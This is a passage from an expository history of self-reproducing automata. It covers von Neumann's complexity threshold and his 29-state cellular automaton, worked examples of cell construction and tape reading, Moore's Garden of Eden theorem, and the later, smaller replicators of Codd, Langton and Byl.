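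Von Neumann's method could not have established the minimum number of parts. A working design with N parts shows that the minimum is no greater than N. Proving that nothing smaller would work requires ruling out every smaller machine, and he offered no such argument. He conceded this limitation in the 1952 manuscript. The figure in the millions is best read as a guess about the size of the machine he was planning. Others later designed replicators with far fewer parts, though people disagree about whether all of them should count.

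He had a reasonable defence for proceeding without a definition. Physicists had discussed simple mechanical and thermal systems long before they arrived at the right concepts of energy and entropy. He thought that complication would likewise become definable only after people had studied some critical examples in detail, and he meant the self-replicating machine to be one of them. He also said that a threshold agreed with results in formal logic from his earlier lectures. The obvious parallel is Turing's universal machine, which has a minimum complexity of its own. This made the threshold plausible but did not prove it.

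A group of engineers at the University of Michigan later tried to calculate it. Menezes and Kabamba (2008), in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, wrote that von Neumann had defined neither complexity nor degeneracy, and cited a literature survey that found no published value for the threshold in the following sixty years. (This is a little harsh. He did say that building is degenerative when the product is less complex than its builder, so the missing definition was that of complexity.)

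The Michigan theory replaces complexity with the ability to have descendants. Let M₀ be the set of all machines under consideration, M₁ the set of machines that can build at least one machine in M₀, M₂ the set of machines that can build at least one machine in M₁, and so on. Each set lies within the one before. If the number of machines is finite, the sets eventually stop shrinking at some set Mᵨ. Machines in Mᵨ have rank ρ, and any other machine's rank is the number of the last set it belongs to.

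Suppose there are four machines. P can build only Q, Q can build only S, S cannot build any machine, and T can build only a copy of T. The sets are then:

M₀ = {P, Q, S, T}

M₁ = {P, Q, T}

M₂ = {P, T}

M₃ = {T}, and every later set is the same.

S has rank 0, Q has rank 1, P has rank 2 and T has rank 3. Only T can produce a machine of its own rank, and the threshold is 3. *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems* (Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy, 2011) proves that a machine can avoid producing lower-ranked offspring if and only if its rank reaches this threshold. It then uses the threshold to derive the least information needed to specify such a machine and the minimum length of its description in a given language.

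Kabamba and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated robot arm that moves in a plane and assembles another arm from components. Small positioning errors grew from one generation to the next until reproduction failed. When the arm could sense and correct its errors, reproduction continued. Both outcomes agreed with the thresholds they calculated. In their example, an arm with a perfect description can still place parts slightly wrong, a cause of degeneration that von Neumann's theoretical machines do not have.

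However, this theory covers only half of von Neumann's claim. T may be a very simple machine, since rank measures only whether a line can continue. Rank also cannot rise from parent to offspring, because a parent that can build a machine in a set Mᵢ must itself belong to Mᵢ₊₁. The calculated threshold therefore marks the point where decline can stop, but it does not show when machines start to produce others more complicated than themselves.

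### How much "explosive" claims

Von Neumann's wording requires only that each machine can produce a more complex one. If a machine has a million parts and each generation adds one part, a descendant a thousand generations later has 1,001,000 parts, or 0.1 percent more. If each generation instead adds one percent, that descendant has about 21 billion parts. Both cases fit his description, but only the second would ordinarily be called explosive growth. He did not say which to expect, or how long a generation would take.

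Von Neumann's later design, a grid of cells, allows exponential growth only for a limited time. Each cell responds only to itself and its four nearest neighbours, so an influence spreads by at most one cell per time step. An influence that starts in a single cell can reach at most 2t² + 2t + 1 cells in t steps. The space that a machine and its descendants occupy, and therefore the number of working cells in any one of them, can grow no faster than roughly the square of the elapsed time.

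Von Neumann also did not propose a measure of intelligence. "Complication" included the ability to do difficult things, so a more intelligent machine might well count as more complicated. But no machine in the lecture examines its own design, judges it and devises a better one. Anyone who reads the passage as an early argument for rapid self-enhancement has to add that step.

Von Neumann's only prediction in the passage is that somebody would estimate the minimum number of parts "before terribly long". He did not forecast what machines would become, or when. He was similarly careful after the Hixon talk, when the biologist Paul Weiss asked how evolution could have prepared the nervous system for all the kinds of damage it survives. Von Neumann replied that he would not try to explain how evolution had reached any given point, and discussed only how machines can detect and correct errors.

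### A network of replicators

Barry McMullin gave a more favourable account of the design in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000). He argued that von Neumann was trying to explain how complexity can grow through evolution, and that self-replication alone would have been too easy a problem. On this reading, von Neumann's main achievement was to describe a huge family of self-replicating machines that mutations can connect.

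The family follows from the generality of A. For any D that A can build and that does not interfere with R, the machine R + D will reproduce when supplied with φ(R + D). Some members of the family have a simple D and others a very complicated one. Mutations in the description of D lead from one member to another, so a line of machines could pass from simple to complex forms and still reproduce at every step. A replicator that depends on a special trick may stop reproducing after any small change. There would then be no path from it to anything better, even if a much more complicated replicator exists.

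A description of just four links shows how the paths work. To get from 0000 to 1111, a line needs four single changes, for instance:

0000 → 0001 → 0011 → 0111 → 1111

If each of these chains describes something that A can build, all five machines reproduce, and the changes may occur many generations apart. If 0011 is nonsense and makes A stop halfway, the line cannot take this path, but it can go through 0101 instead. The four changes can occur in 24 orders, and only four of them pass through 0011, so the line can still reach the same final machine by another path.

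The network requires a constructor that can build both simple and complicated machines, and von Neumann's universal constructor can do this. A must also be able to build from enough of the altered descriptions, and the resulting D must not disturb R. For complexity to grow without limit, some mutations must also lengthen the chain. The number of usable altered descriptions depends on the code, and von Neumann did not work it out. In many computer languages, most random changes to a program break it.

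McMullin did not claim that evolution would follow these paths just because they exist. Natural selection would have to favour the more complicated machines along the way, and von Neumann's replicators are so fragile that they could hardly compete with one another and survive. The paths also run in both directions, so random mutations can lead back to simpler machines. Still, the design removes one obstacle to growing complexity by showing that a chain of working replicators can connect a simple machine to a complicated one.

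Rocha takes a similar but stronger view, that von Neumann was looking for the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection, rather than trying to show how machines can reproduce. The fifth lecture lends this some support, since it starts with the paradox of complication and ends with heritable mutations. The 1952 manuscript fits less well, because its five questions treat self-reproduction separately from evolution. It seems safer to conclude that von Neumann cared about both and made much more progress on self-reproduction.

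### Experience and conflict in the 1952 manuscript

Von Neumann returned to evolution in the manuscript's section 1.8, which is less than a page long. He suggested two ways that changes might be less haphazard than random mutations.

One was to let machines revise the description that they pass on. Von Neumann saw "no difficulty" in adding devices that alter it in response to stimuli that the machine has received. In the 1949 notation, such a device would first change the parent's chain:

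(R + D) + φ(R + D) → (R + D) + φ(R + D′)

The parent's own D does not change. When the parent next reproduces, A builds D′ from the altered chain and B copies that chain, so the offspring is (R + D′) + φ(R + D′). The parent's descendants thus inherit the change its experience made to the chain, which biologists call the inheritance of acquired characteristics.

Von Neumann's confidence was reasonable when it came to writing on the tape, since the same manuscript contains a design for a unit that reads, writes and erases symbols there. His earlier learning circuit shows that a network can also keep a record of experience. The hard part is turning that record into a useful change of design. Suppose a machine often fails to grip a certain kind of part. Its device has to work out which feature of the gripper is at fault, and then which links of the chain determine that feature. It also needs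 a test of whether the new gripper is better, which requires the missing definition of "efficiency".

He allowed such devices to alter the description of R as well as that of D. This would let experience improve the machinery of reproduction itself, but a mistake there could leave the offspring sterile. This was the closest he came in these works to a machine that improves on its own design. He called the idea a step in the right direction that would need "very considerable additional analyses" before it became really relevant. The manuscript breaks off before the few further remarks he promised.

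The other suggestion was natural selection through conflict between machines. He had worked to prevent such conflicts in the preceding sections. Machines in the grid cannot easily move, so each offspring needs its own place. A parent that tried to build a second offspring on the site of the first would at best destroy the first. More likely, the first offspring would already be active and would disrupt the work.

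If each machine has only one offspring, every parent can build at the same offset from itself, say x cells across and y cells up. The second generation then lies 2x across and 2y up from the founder, the third lies 3x across and 3y up, and a large enough offset keeps them all apart. If each machine reproduces repeatedly, it must choose a new position every time. The rule for choosing must keep all descendants, any D they produce and the paths along which they build from interfering with one another. Von Neumann thought that suitable arithmetical rules could do this without much trouble.

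On an endless grid, with rules like these and a single founder, the machines would never meet and there would be no selection among them. Conflict begins when an expanding family runs into other active machines. In section 1.7 von Neumann described the result as "unforeseeable malfunctions". In section 1.8 he returned to these collisions and noted that conflicts between organisms are believed to be an important mechanism of evolution. Taylor writes that von Neumann mentioned interactions between machines only for the harm they might do, and did not consider that they might drive greater complexity. This is true of nearly everything he wrote on the subject, but the last paragraph of section 1.8 is a brief exception.

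Collisions alone would not produce selection, because if two machines meet and both break down, neither gains anything. The outcome has to depend on a difference that offspring inherit. For example, D′ might shield a machine from stray signals while its neighbour, with the old D, stops working. Machines with D′ would then leave more descendants, and D would no longer be an idle by-product. Selection would still favour complexity only where the more complicated machine was better at surviving or reproducing. Von Neumann described no such case. He wrote that the conditions under which selection could be effective might be "quite complicated ones, but they deserve study", and he seems to have done little or no further work on the manuscript after 1953.

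## The cellular automaton of Ulam and von Neumann, 1950–1953

Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-American mathematician who had also worked on the atomic bomb, came up with the grid in which these families of machines would have met and collided. He and von Neumann were discussing the machine that floats among loose parts when Ulam suggested that a space divided into cells would be easier to treat with logic and mathematics. The cells in such a space stay where they are, and only their states change. Mathematicians now call this a cellular automaton, a grid of identical cells in which each cell updates its state at every time step by one fixed rule that depends on the cell and its neighbours.

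Burks does not date the conversation in his edition of von Neumann, but he cites *Random Processes and Transformations*, a paper Ulam presented in 1950. It briefly describes a cellular framework and mentions that Ulam and von Neumann had considered it. The idea therefore dates from 1950 or earlier, and Freitas and Merkle place Ulam's suggestion in the late 1940s.

Von Neumann designed the cellular machine later than Ulam's suggestion. His widow, Klara, told Burks she was "quite positive" that he began the manuscript in late September 1952. On 28 October he sent the first chapter to Herman Goldstine, who had worked with him on computers, and wrote that the next would describe a model in which every cell has "about 30 states". He presented the model in the last of four lectures at Princeton University in March 1953. Accounts that date the cellular machine to the 1940s therefore confuse it with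 either Ulam's suggestion or the earlier machine made of floating parts.

According to Goldstine, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, von Neumann first imagined the grid in three dimensions and bought the largest available box of Tinker Toys, a children's construction set, to build a model of it. Goldstine and the engineer Julian Bigelow showed him that two dimensions were enough.

### What the grid leaves out

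A complete theory of the floating machine would need exact rules for how parts drift, touch, turn and join. These are difficult to write. For example, Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, notes that a constructor has to find the right part and bring a welding organ to the right spot on it, so either the welding organ needs its own senses or the machine has to coordinate it with a separate sensor. Burks doubted that exact rules for the parts would teach much, because they are too far from real physics and chemistry to be interesting in themselves and do not help with questions of control and organisation. He also thought that von Neumann's interest in fast parallel computers had probably drawn him to the grid.

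Von Neumann's reasoning was similar. He wanted to postpone chemistry, forces, motion and as much geometry as possible, and to study only the logic of construction. In a grid, building a part means switching a cell from an inactive state to a working one. He compared this to a body forming new nerve cells by converting inert tissue already in place. He said that nerves do not actually grow this way, but the comparison suits a world in which nothing moves.

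Von Neumann also required every cell to obey the same rule. This made his task harder, because he could not use the obvious layout for a computer, which puts different kinds of components in different cells, such as "and" elements in some and "or" elements in others. He counted the uniform grid among the main results of the work. A machine in his grid differs from the empty space around it only in the states of its cells.

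The space in the cellular design is quite elaborate. Each empty cell already contains everything it needs to become any component, and the supply never runs out, whereas the floating machine had to catch its parts. The cellular design is therefore a more rigorous answer to the logical part of the question than the earlier sketch, but it is further from addressing how a physical machine would get its materials.

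### The 29 states

The grid is an infinite plane of square cells, and time advances in whole steps. A cell's next state depends on its own present state and those of the four cells that share an edge with it. Von Neumann considered including the four diagonal neighbours but found that four neighbours gave him simpler tools.

Each cell is in one of 29 states, which fall into five groups. A cell is "excited" when it is carrying a signal, or pulse, and "quiet" otherwise.

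| Group | Number of states | What the cells do |
|---|---|---|
| Unexcitable | 1 | Serve as empty space, and as insulation between working parts |
| Sensitised | 8 | Mark the temporary stages between an empty cell and a working one |
| Confluent | 4 | Combine signals, split them, and turn ordinary signals into special ones |
| Ordinary transmission | 8 (four directions, each quiet or excited) | Carry the signals used for logic, build cells, and erase special transmission cells |
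| Special transmission | 8 (four directions, each quiet or excited) | Carry signals mainly for construction, build cells, and erase ordinary transmission and confluent cells |

A transmission cell points at one neighbour. It passes its signal only to that neighbour and can receive signals on its other three sides. A confluent cell has no direction. Its output comes two steps after its input, so it needs four states to store both its present output and its next one.

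In words, the rule is as follows:

1. An unexcitable cell, called "empty" from here on, stays empty until an excited transmission cell of either kind points at it. It then enters the first sensitised state.
2. A sensitised cell changes at every step. It records a 1 if an excited transmission cell points at it, and a 0 if none does. After three or four digits it becomes a working cell, and the digits determine which kind.
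3. A transmission cell is excited at the next step if an excited transmission cell of the same kind points at it, or if one of its neighbours is an excited confluent cell. A signal from the cell in front of it has no such effect. Without a signal, it becomes or stays quiet.
4. A confluent cell takes its input from the ordinary transmission cells that point at it. If there is at least one, and all of them are excited, the confluent cell is excited two steps later. It then excites all neighbouring transmission cells, of both kinds, except those that point at it.
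5. Erasure overrides the two previous rules. If an excited special cell points at an ordinary transmission cell or a confluent cell, the target becomes empty. An excited ordinary transmission cell does the same to a special one.

The automaton needs two kinds of transmission cell because a signal that erased the cells of its own wire could never travel along it. The signals that erase ordinary wires therefore have to travel along wires of another kind.

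Five cells with 29 states each can be arranged in 29⁵, or 20,511,149, ways, and a rule assigns one of 29 next states to each arrangement. The number of possible rules is therefore 29 raised to the power 20,511,149, or roughly a 1 followed by thirty million zeros. Von Neumann developed his rule by adding states one group at a time, whenever the machine he had in mind needed a new ability, rather than by searching through the possible rules. Others later found grids with fewer states.

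### Building and erasing a cell

There are nine kinds of working cell: four ordinary arrows, four special arrows and the confluent cell. Each has its own code, which begins with the pulse that sensitises the empty cell:

| Pulses | Cell produced |
|---|---|
| 10000 | Ordinary, pointing right |
| 10001 | Ordinary, pointing up |
| 1001 | Ordinary, pointing left |
| 1010 | Ordinary, pointing down |
| 1011 | Special, pointing right |
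| 1100 | Special, pointing up |
| 1101 | Special, pointing left |
| 1110 | Special, pointing down |
| 1111 | Confluent |

Three digits after the opening pulse can distinguish only eight cases, so two of the codes need a fourth digit. Each of the eight sensitised states records the digits received so far in an unfinished code: none, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11 or 000.

Suppose an ordinary cell P points right at an empty cell Q, and the sequence 1010 comes along the wire through P. The table shows both cells at each step.

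| Time | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Excited | Empty |
| 1 | Quiet | Sensitised, no digits yet |
| 2 | Excited | Sensitised, record 0 |
| 3 | Quiet | Sensitised, record 01 |
| 4 | Quiet | Ordinary cell pointing down |

A gap counts as a digit, just as a pulse does. If the second pulse came one step late, Q would record 001 and point left. Construction signals therefore need exact timing, but most of the machine's parts can wait for each other.

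Every new cell starts out quiet, and a pattern of only empty cells and quiet working cells never changes by itself. A half-built machine therefore does not start running and disturb the construction. Once the machine is complete, its parent sends it a starting pulse.

A single pulse of the opposite kind erases a cell. To erase an ordinary cell, a machine therefore has to convert an ordinary signal into a special one, which it does with a confluent cell. Suppose four cells lie in a row: an ordinary cell P pointing right, a confluent cell Q, a special cell R pointing right, and an ordinary cell T to be erased. A single pulse passes through P.

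| Time | P | Q | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Excited | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
| 1 | Quiet | Will be excited next | Quiet | Quiet |
| 2 | Quiet | Excited | Quiet | Quiet |
| 3 | Quiet | Quiet | Excited | Quiet |
| 4 | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Empty |

If T had been excited at time 3, it would still have passed its signal on at time 4 as it became empty. A signal that reached T together with the erasing pulse would have been lost.

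If more pulses follow the first one, they start to build a new cell in the same place, since special pulses can build cells just as ordinary ones can. The sequence 11011 therefore replaces an ordinary cell with a special one pointing right. The first 1 erases the old cell, and the remaining 1011 is the code for the new one. Von Neumann used such replacements frequently.

Burks gives a very small example of growth. He arranges three ordinary cells and one confluent cell in a closed loop, which holds five digits because the confluent cell stores two. The sequence 10000 circulates in the loop forever and also feeds into a wire. The first 10000 adds a right-pointing cell to the end of the wire. The next passes through that cell and adds another, so the wire gets one cell longer every six steps. The wire grows, but this isn't reproduction because the wire contains no second loop.

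### Wires, logic and pulses

A row of ordinary transmission cells pointing the same way forms a wire, and a signal moves along it one cell per step. A wire turns a corner where one of its cells points in a new direction. Where two wires lead into the same transmission cell, a signal on either excites it, so the cell acts as an OR gate. A confluent cell with two wires pointing at it acts as an AND gate. With only one incoming wire, it acts as a junction and can send the signal out on up to three sides.

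Von Neumann's automaton has no type of cell that performs the logical operation "not". Such a cell would have to be active whenever it received no signal, and von Neumann was reluctant to fill his grid with parts that were never at rest. Instead, one signal blocks another by erasing a cell in the wire that carries it, and later pulses rebuild the cell.

The confluent cell's two-step delay also allows a machine to produce two pulses an odd number of steps apart. In a square grid, any two routes between the same two cells differ in length by an even number of cells, as colouring the squares like a chessboard shows. With transmission cells alone, a machine that splits a pulse and sends it by two routes can therefore produce pulses two or four steps apart, but never one or three. Replacing a transmission cell on one route with a confluent cell delays that pulse by one extra step. Von Neumann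 had considered a different type of grid, or longer codes with more sensitised states, but giving the confluent cell a longer delay was simpler.

Von Neumann used these pieces to design standard parts, which he called organs. The simplest is the pulser, which turns a single incoming pulse into a fixed sequence. To produce 10010001, which has pulses in the first, fourth and eighth places, the pulser splits the incoming signal among three routes. The second and third routes take three and seven steps longer than the first, so the pulses leave the shared exit in the right pattern. He gave a method for designing a pulser for any sequence, along with formulas for its height, width and delay.

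The decoder does the reverse. It receives a sequence and emits one pulse if the sequence has pulses in all the required places. The decoder for 10010001 also has three routes, but here the earliest pulse takes the longest route. The three pulses then arrive together at confluent cells, which let a signal through only if all the expected pulses are present. Extra pulses make no difference, so the decoder also responds to 11010011, which has pulses in all three required places, but not to 10000001, which lacks one. Von Neumann knew how to build a stricter device but did not need it here.

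A periodic pulser repeats its sequence until a second signal turns it off. It sends the sequence round a closed loop that passes through a confluent cell. The "off" signal becomes a run of special pulses aimed at that cell, five for each round of erasing and rebuilding. The first pulse erases the cell, and the other four are 1111, the code for a new confluent cell. A sequence of eight digits takes two rounds in a row. The loop cannot pass anything on during this time, so the old sequence dies out and the pulser can be used again. A periodic pulser that emits an unbroken stream of pulses works as a memory for one binary digit. When it is on, its pulses let an "and" cell elsewhere pass other signals.

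Wires are also hard to cross on a flat surface. A transmission cell has only one output, so two wires that meet in a cell merge. Von Neumann therefore let many connections share one wire, which he called a coded channel. Each entrance has a pulser that sends its own code, and each exit has a decoder for one code. If all the codes have the same length and the same number of pulses, none of them contains another, so a decoder responds only to its own. Two codes sent too close together could still overlap and form a third, so he worked out how long each entrance has to wait after another has sent a signal.

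The grid allows any number of cells to be active at once, but von Neumann made little use of this. His machine works mostly like the computers he had designed, with one organ active at a time. The main exception is the control of the tape.

### Reaching a distant cell

A machine in the grid is a pattern of states, so moving it would mean building the same pattern elsewhere and erasing the original, which von Neumann judged to be about as complex as reproduction. Instead, the machine stays in place and grows a wire to the building site. It sends signals along the wire to make the new cell, then removes the wire.

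Burks added an example to the book in which a machine has to create a confluent cell at a target location. Three empty cells lie in a row to the right of the machine, and the target lies directly below the third. The machine can send either ordinary or special pulses into the first cell.

| Pulses sent | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
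| Ordinary: 10000, 10000, 1010, 1111 | Ordinary, right | Ordinary, right | Ordinary, down | Confluent |
| Special: 11011, 11011, 1 | Special, right | Special, right | Empty | Confluent |
| Ordinary: 110000, 1 | Ordinary, right | Empty | Empty | Confluent |
| Special: 1 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Confluent |

The first batch of pulses lays the wire and then builds the target cell. Each later batch converts the remaining wire to the other kind, so that a final pulse can travel to its far end and erase the last cell. The operation takes 37 steps and leaves only the new cell.

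The machine must be able to erase the wire because it may have to build something else where the wire ran. To fill a three-by-three block of cells, for example, it has to run the wire through the outer ring to reach the middle cell, and the ring cell that carries the wire may need a different state in the finished block.

A machine can produce any finite pattern of quiet cells by repeating the procedure. A machine that simply stored all the necessary pulses in two long wires and let them run out could not copy itself, because the stored pulses would always take up more cells than the pattern they produced. Von Neumann's plan of a constructor, a copier and a controller avoids this problem because the machine translates a description on a tape into pulses. Burks later built the wire-growing technique into a constructing arm.

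### The tape and the loop that reads it

The tape is a horizontal row of cells, x₀, x₁, x₂, …, that begins beside the machine and extends to the right. An empty cell stands for 0, and an ordinary cell pointing down stands for 1. Beyond the last 1, the tape is indistinguishable from empty space, so the machine cannot run into an end.

To read cell xₙ, the machine uses a wire that runs along the top of the tape, turns down through xₙ itself, and comes back along the underside. Von Neumann called this the connecting loop. The machine sends the sequence 10101 into it:

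- If xₙ holds a 1, it is already a downward arrow, and all five digits pass through. The machine gets back 10101.
- If xₙ holds a 0, the cell is empty. The first four digits, 1010, turn it into a downward arrow, just as they did in the worked example above. Only the last pulse passes through, and the machine gets back a single 1.

A dedicated organ tells the two answers apart. The sequence 1010, without the last pulse, would also have distinguished the two cases, but a 0 would then have produced no answer. The machine would have needed the exact time at which an answer was due, which depends on how far away xₙ is. The fifth digit ensures that an answer always comes back.

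Reading a 0 turns it into a 1, so the machine has to restore the 0 if it is to stay there, as well as write any new digit. To write a 1, it leaves the cell alone. To write a 0, it has to erase the cell, which takes a special pulse, and the loop consists of ordinary cells. In von Neumann's first version of the procedure, the machine converts the upper wire and back again:

1. It sends the special sequence 11011 n times, which turns the n cells above x₀ to xₙ₋₁ into special cells one after another.
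2. It sends the special sequence 111101. The first five digits turn the cell above xₙ into a special cell pointing down, and the last pulse goes through it and erases xₙ.
3. It sends the ordinary sequence 110000 n times, which turns the same n cells back into ordinary ones.
4. It sends the ordinary sequence 11010, which restores the downward arrow above xₙ.

The first and third stages require the machine to repeat something exactly n times, but a control unit with a fixed number of states cannot store n when it can be arbitrarily large. Von Neumann solved this with a second loop, the timing loop, which runs out and back below the tape and whose length always matches n. A pulse takes 2n + 2 steps to go round it once and 6n + 6 to go round three times.

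Since 110000 has six digits, n repetitions take 6n steps. To time them, the machine can switch on a periodic pulser, send a pulse round the timing loop three times, and switch the pulser off when the pulse returns. For n = 1,000, the repetitions should last 6,000 steps, but the three trips take 6,006. The difference is six steps for every n, so a fixed delay inside the control unit corrects it, along with the delay of the organ that counts the trips. The other sequence, 11011, has only five digits, so he added a harmless 0 at the end to make six. The loop's physical length represents n, so the machine never has to express n as a number.

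After each reading, the constructing unit, which carries out the instructions, decides what digit to leave in the cell and whether to move one cell left or right, so the control unit does not use absolute positions on the tape either. A Turing machine works the same way, except that here the two loops become one cell longer or shorter while the tape and the machine stay in place.

The machine uses each loop to time changes to the other. It reads xₙ, changes the length of the timing loop, changes the lower half of the connecting loop, writes a 0 if required, and then changes the upper half of the connecting loop. The machine does two things at once here, whereas usually only one organ operates at a time.

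The method is slow. Reading a cell takes a return trip along the tape, and von Neumann's repeated conversions also take time proportional to n, so every operation takes longer as the machine moves outwards. This slowness did not matter for a proof that such a machine was possible. Von Neumann worked out many details only as he went along, and the manuscript breaks off when the tape unit is nearly finished, before the design of the constructing unit. Burks later replaced the tape unit with a simpler one and completed the machine.

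### The models he did not write up

Von Neumann meant the 29-state grid to be the first of several models. In an October 1952 letter to Goldstine, he announced two more chapters, one on a model based on fatigue and one on a continuous model. He mentioned both in his Princeton lectures the following spring but never wrote the chapters. Most of what is known about them comes from Burks, who relied partly on what von Neumann had told other people.

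The fatigue model would have kept the grid but changed the contents of the cells. The 29 states look contrived, and von Neumann hoped to obtain them from something more like a real nerve cell. After firing, a nerve cell cannot fire again for a short time, and then for a while it fires only in response to a stronger stimulus than usual. (Physiologists call this refractoriness and use "fatigue" for a slower effect of repeated firing.) An idealised neuron of this kind needs several internal states to record how long ago it fired. In the last Princeton lecture, von Neumann suggested that a neuron that needs two active inputs to fire and has a fatigue period of six steps might supply most of the 29 states. He never explained in detail how this would work, and Burks had to reconstruct a plausible version.

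The continuous model would have had no cells. Quantities would vary smoothly from place to place, as temperature or the concentration of a chemical does, and would change according to equations like those for diffusion in a fluid. Von Neumann expected that about the same things would be possible in a continuous space as in a grid. He expected the mathematics to be much harder, but the results to be more satisfactory and more widely applicable if anyone managed it. Burks suggested that diffusion was a natural choice because a nerve cell fires when sodium ions flow into it and recovers when potassium ions flow out.

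The equations would have had to be non-linear. In a linear system, the effect of two causes together is the sum of their separate effects, so no part can act as an "and" element, which responds to two signals together but to neither alone. Burks compared the plan with Turing's *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, which used diffusion equations, almost all of them linear, to explain how patterns form in living things.

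Burks also lists a probabilistic model, in which chance would partly determine a cell's next state. The evidence for it is weaker, since the letter to Goldstine does not mention such a chapter. Burks inferred it from von Neumann's lifelong interest in probability, his habit of mentioning random mutations whenever he discussed self-reproduction, and his January 1952 lectures on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Burks thought that a full answer to von Neumann's question about evolution would have amounted to such a model.

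## Smaller replicators and what counts as replication, 1962–2013

In 1962, four years before von Neumann's manuscript appeared in print, the American mathematician Edward Moore defined replication by counting copies. A finite pattern C in an otherwise empty infinite grid replicates if, for every number N, the grid at some time contains at least N copies of C. A pattern that makes nine copies and then stops does not qualify. Sayama and Nehaniv point out that Moore used a pattern surrounded by empty cells to represent an individual organism. His definition requires exact copies but doesn't specify how they must be made, and later writers disagreed mainly about that omission.

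### Patterns that can never arise

Moore also proved that many grids contain patterns that no earlier pattern can produce. They can appear only at the start, so the mathematician John Tukey named them Garden of Eden patterns.

In von Neumann's grid, a newly sensitised cell with confluent cells on all four sides is a small example of a pattern that no earlier pattern can produce. An empty cell becomes sensitised only when a neighbouring excited transmission cell points at it. One step later, that neighbour is either still a transmission cell or, if a pulse has erased it, empty, so it cannot be one of the four confluent cells.

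Moore proved that a grid must have unreachable patterns if two different patterns, in the same surroundings, always lead to the same result one step later, so that information about the earlier pattern is lost. This happens in von Neumann's grid, where a pulse that erases a quiet ordinary cell leaves an empty cell whichever way the cell's arrow pointed.

The proof compares two numbers. Let each cell have s possible states, and let the pair fit into a block of n × n cells that can hold P patterns in all. Two of the P patterns have the same effect, so the block has at most P − 1 different effects. Now build a large square from k × k blocks. It fixes the next state of every cell inside it except those along its edge, which also depend on cells outside. For the inner cells, this gives:

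possible outcomes ≤ (P − 1)^(k²)

conceivable patterns = P^(k²) / s^(4kn − 4)

The duplicate reduces the number of outcomes by a factor that grows with k², the area of the square. The missing edge cells reduce the number of patterns by a factor that grows only with k. For large enough k, there are fewer outcomes than patterns, so some patterns have no predecessor. Myhill (1963) proved the reverse in *The converse of Moore's Garden-of-Eden theorem*, showing that a grid with unreachable patterns must contain such a pair.

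Therefore, no machine can build every pattern in von Neumann's grid. A universal constructor needs to build only the finite patterns of quiet cells, which is enough for self-replication. An unreachable pattern cannot replicate, since its first copy would have to arise from an earlier state of the grid.

Finding an unreachable pattern can be hard even when the theorem guarantees that one exists. According to Life Lexicon's *Garden of Eden*, mathematicians knew from the start that Conway's Game of Life, a grid with two states per cell, has such patterns. Roger Banks and others at MIT constructed the first example, measuring 9 by 33 cells, in 1971.

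### Codd's eight states

Edgar Codd, the British computer scientist who later invented the relational database, reduced von Neumann's 29 cell states to eight in his doctoral work, published in 1968. *Codd's Self-Replicating Computer* (Hutton, 2010) repeats a story that he did it to win a beer from a fellow student.

Von Neumann used 16 of his states for arrows, but Codd's wires have no direction of their own. *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* (Langton, 1984) describes them as a row of core cells in state 1 between two rows of sheath cells in state 2, like an insulated cable. A signal is a pair of cells, one in a state from 4 to 7 and the other in state 0, and it always moves away from the 0. Where a wire forks, the signal splits into two copies. When the signals 7 0 and 6 0 reach the end of a wire in that order, they make it one cell longer. Other sequences shorten the wire or make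 it turn a corner.

Codd kept universal construction with a far shorter rule than von Neumann's. cp4space's *Fully self-directed replication* (2018) measures a rule by the number of bits needed to write it out in full. Codd's takes 25,056 bits. By the same formula, von Neumann's takes about 100 million, partly because it has to treat each direction separately. But each of Codd's simpler cells does less, so his machine needs vastly more of them.

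### One cycle of Langton's loop

Christopher Langton, then at the University of Michigan, dropped the requirement of universal construction. Burks had described von Neumann's problem as finding an organisation sufficient for self-reproduction, and Langton asked what was necessary. Researchers had generally required universal construction to exclude trivial cases. Langton objected that the requirement also excludes every known organism, since nobody has shown that any of them is a universal constructor. It probably excludes the first self-replicating molecules as well.

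Langton started from a small component of Codd's machine, a wire bent into a closed loop with a second wire leading out. Signals circulate in the loop forever, and each sends a copy down the exit wire on every lap. Codd had used the loop as a clock, but Langton stored a program in it, which removed the need for a tape, a reading arm and the circuits that decode the tape.

Codd's instructions take six cells to add one cell to a wire, so a loop could hardly contain instructions for another loop of its own size. To save space, Langton made the loop square, so that it needs instructions for only one side and one corner, carried out four times. He also changed the rule so that 7 0 alone lengthens the wire and two 4 0 signals turn it left, where Codd needed four signals. The new signals are more powerful but less general, because Langton moved some of the work from the machine into the rule.

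The finished program has eight instructions, of which six are 7 0 and two are 4 0. They travel anticlockwise round the loop, and each one splits into two copies at the lower right corner. One copy continues round the loop, and the other travels along an arm and takes effect at its tip.

| Time step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The loop has a short arm pointing right |
| 35 | The arm has grown along the bottom of the future loop and turned upwards |
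| 70 | It has completed the right side and turned left |
| 105 | It has completed the top and turned downwards |
| 124 | The arm has met itself and fused, closing the new loop |
| 126 | Signals colliding at the new junction have produced a 5 and a 6 |
| 128 | The 5 has started back towards the parent, removing the connection as it goes |
| 134 | The 6 has broken through the new loop's sheath and begun an arm there |
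| 151 | The new loop is an exact copy of the parent at time 0 |

Each of the first three sides takes 35 steps because a trip round the parent loop takes 28 and the tip of the arm is seven cells further away each time. Once the new loop has closed, the instructions inside it keep circulating. The parent loop has therefore both carried out and copied its instructions, as von Neumann's machine does with those on its tape.

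Meanwhile, the 5 has travelled through the parent's sheath to its next corner and started an arm pointing up. The parent can build on all four sides if there is room. When an arm meets another loop, it retracts and leaves a sheath cell that blocks the parent's own wire, and the circulating instructions disappear one by one at the block. Langton calls the empty loop dead and compares the colony to a coral reef with a living edge. The founder has four offspring, but each has room for only two. According to cp4space, the number of loops grows with the square of the elapsed time, while the number that can still reproduce grows only linearly.

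### Byl's twelve cells

In *Self-Reproduction in Small Cellular Automata* (1989), John Byl, a mathematician in Canada, showed that a self-replicator could be much smaller than Langton's loop. R. C. Newman had assumed that the loop was close to the smallest possible, and had used it to estimate the probability that life arose by chance.

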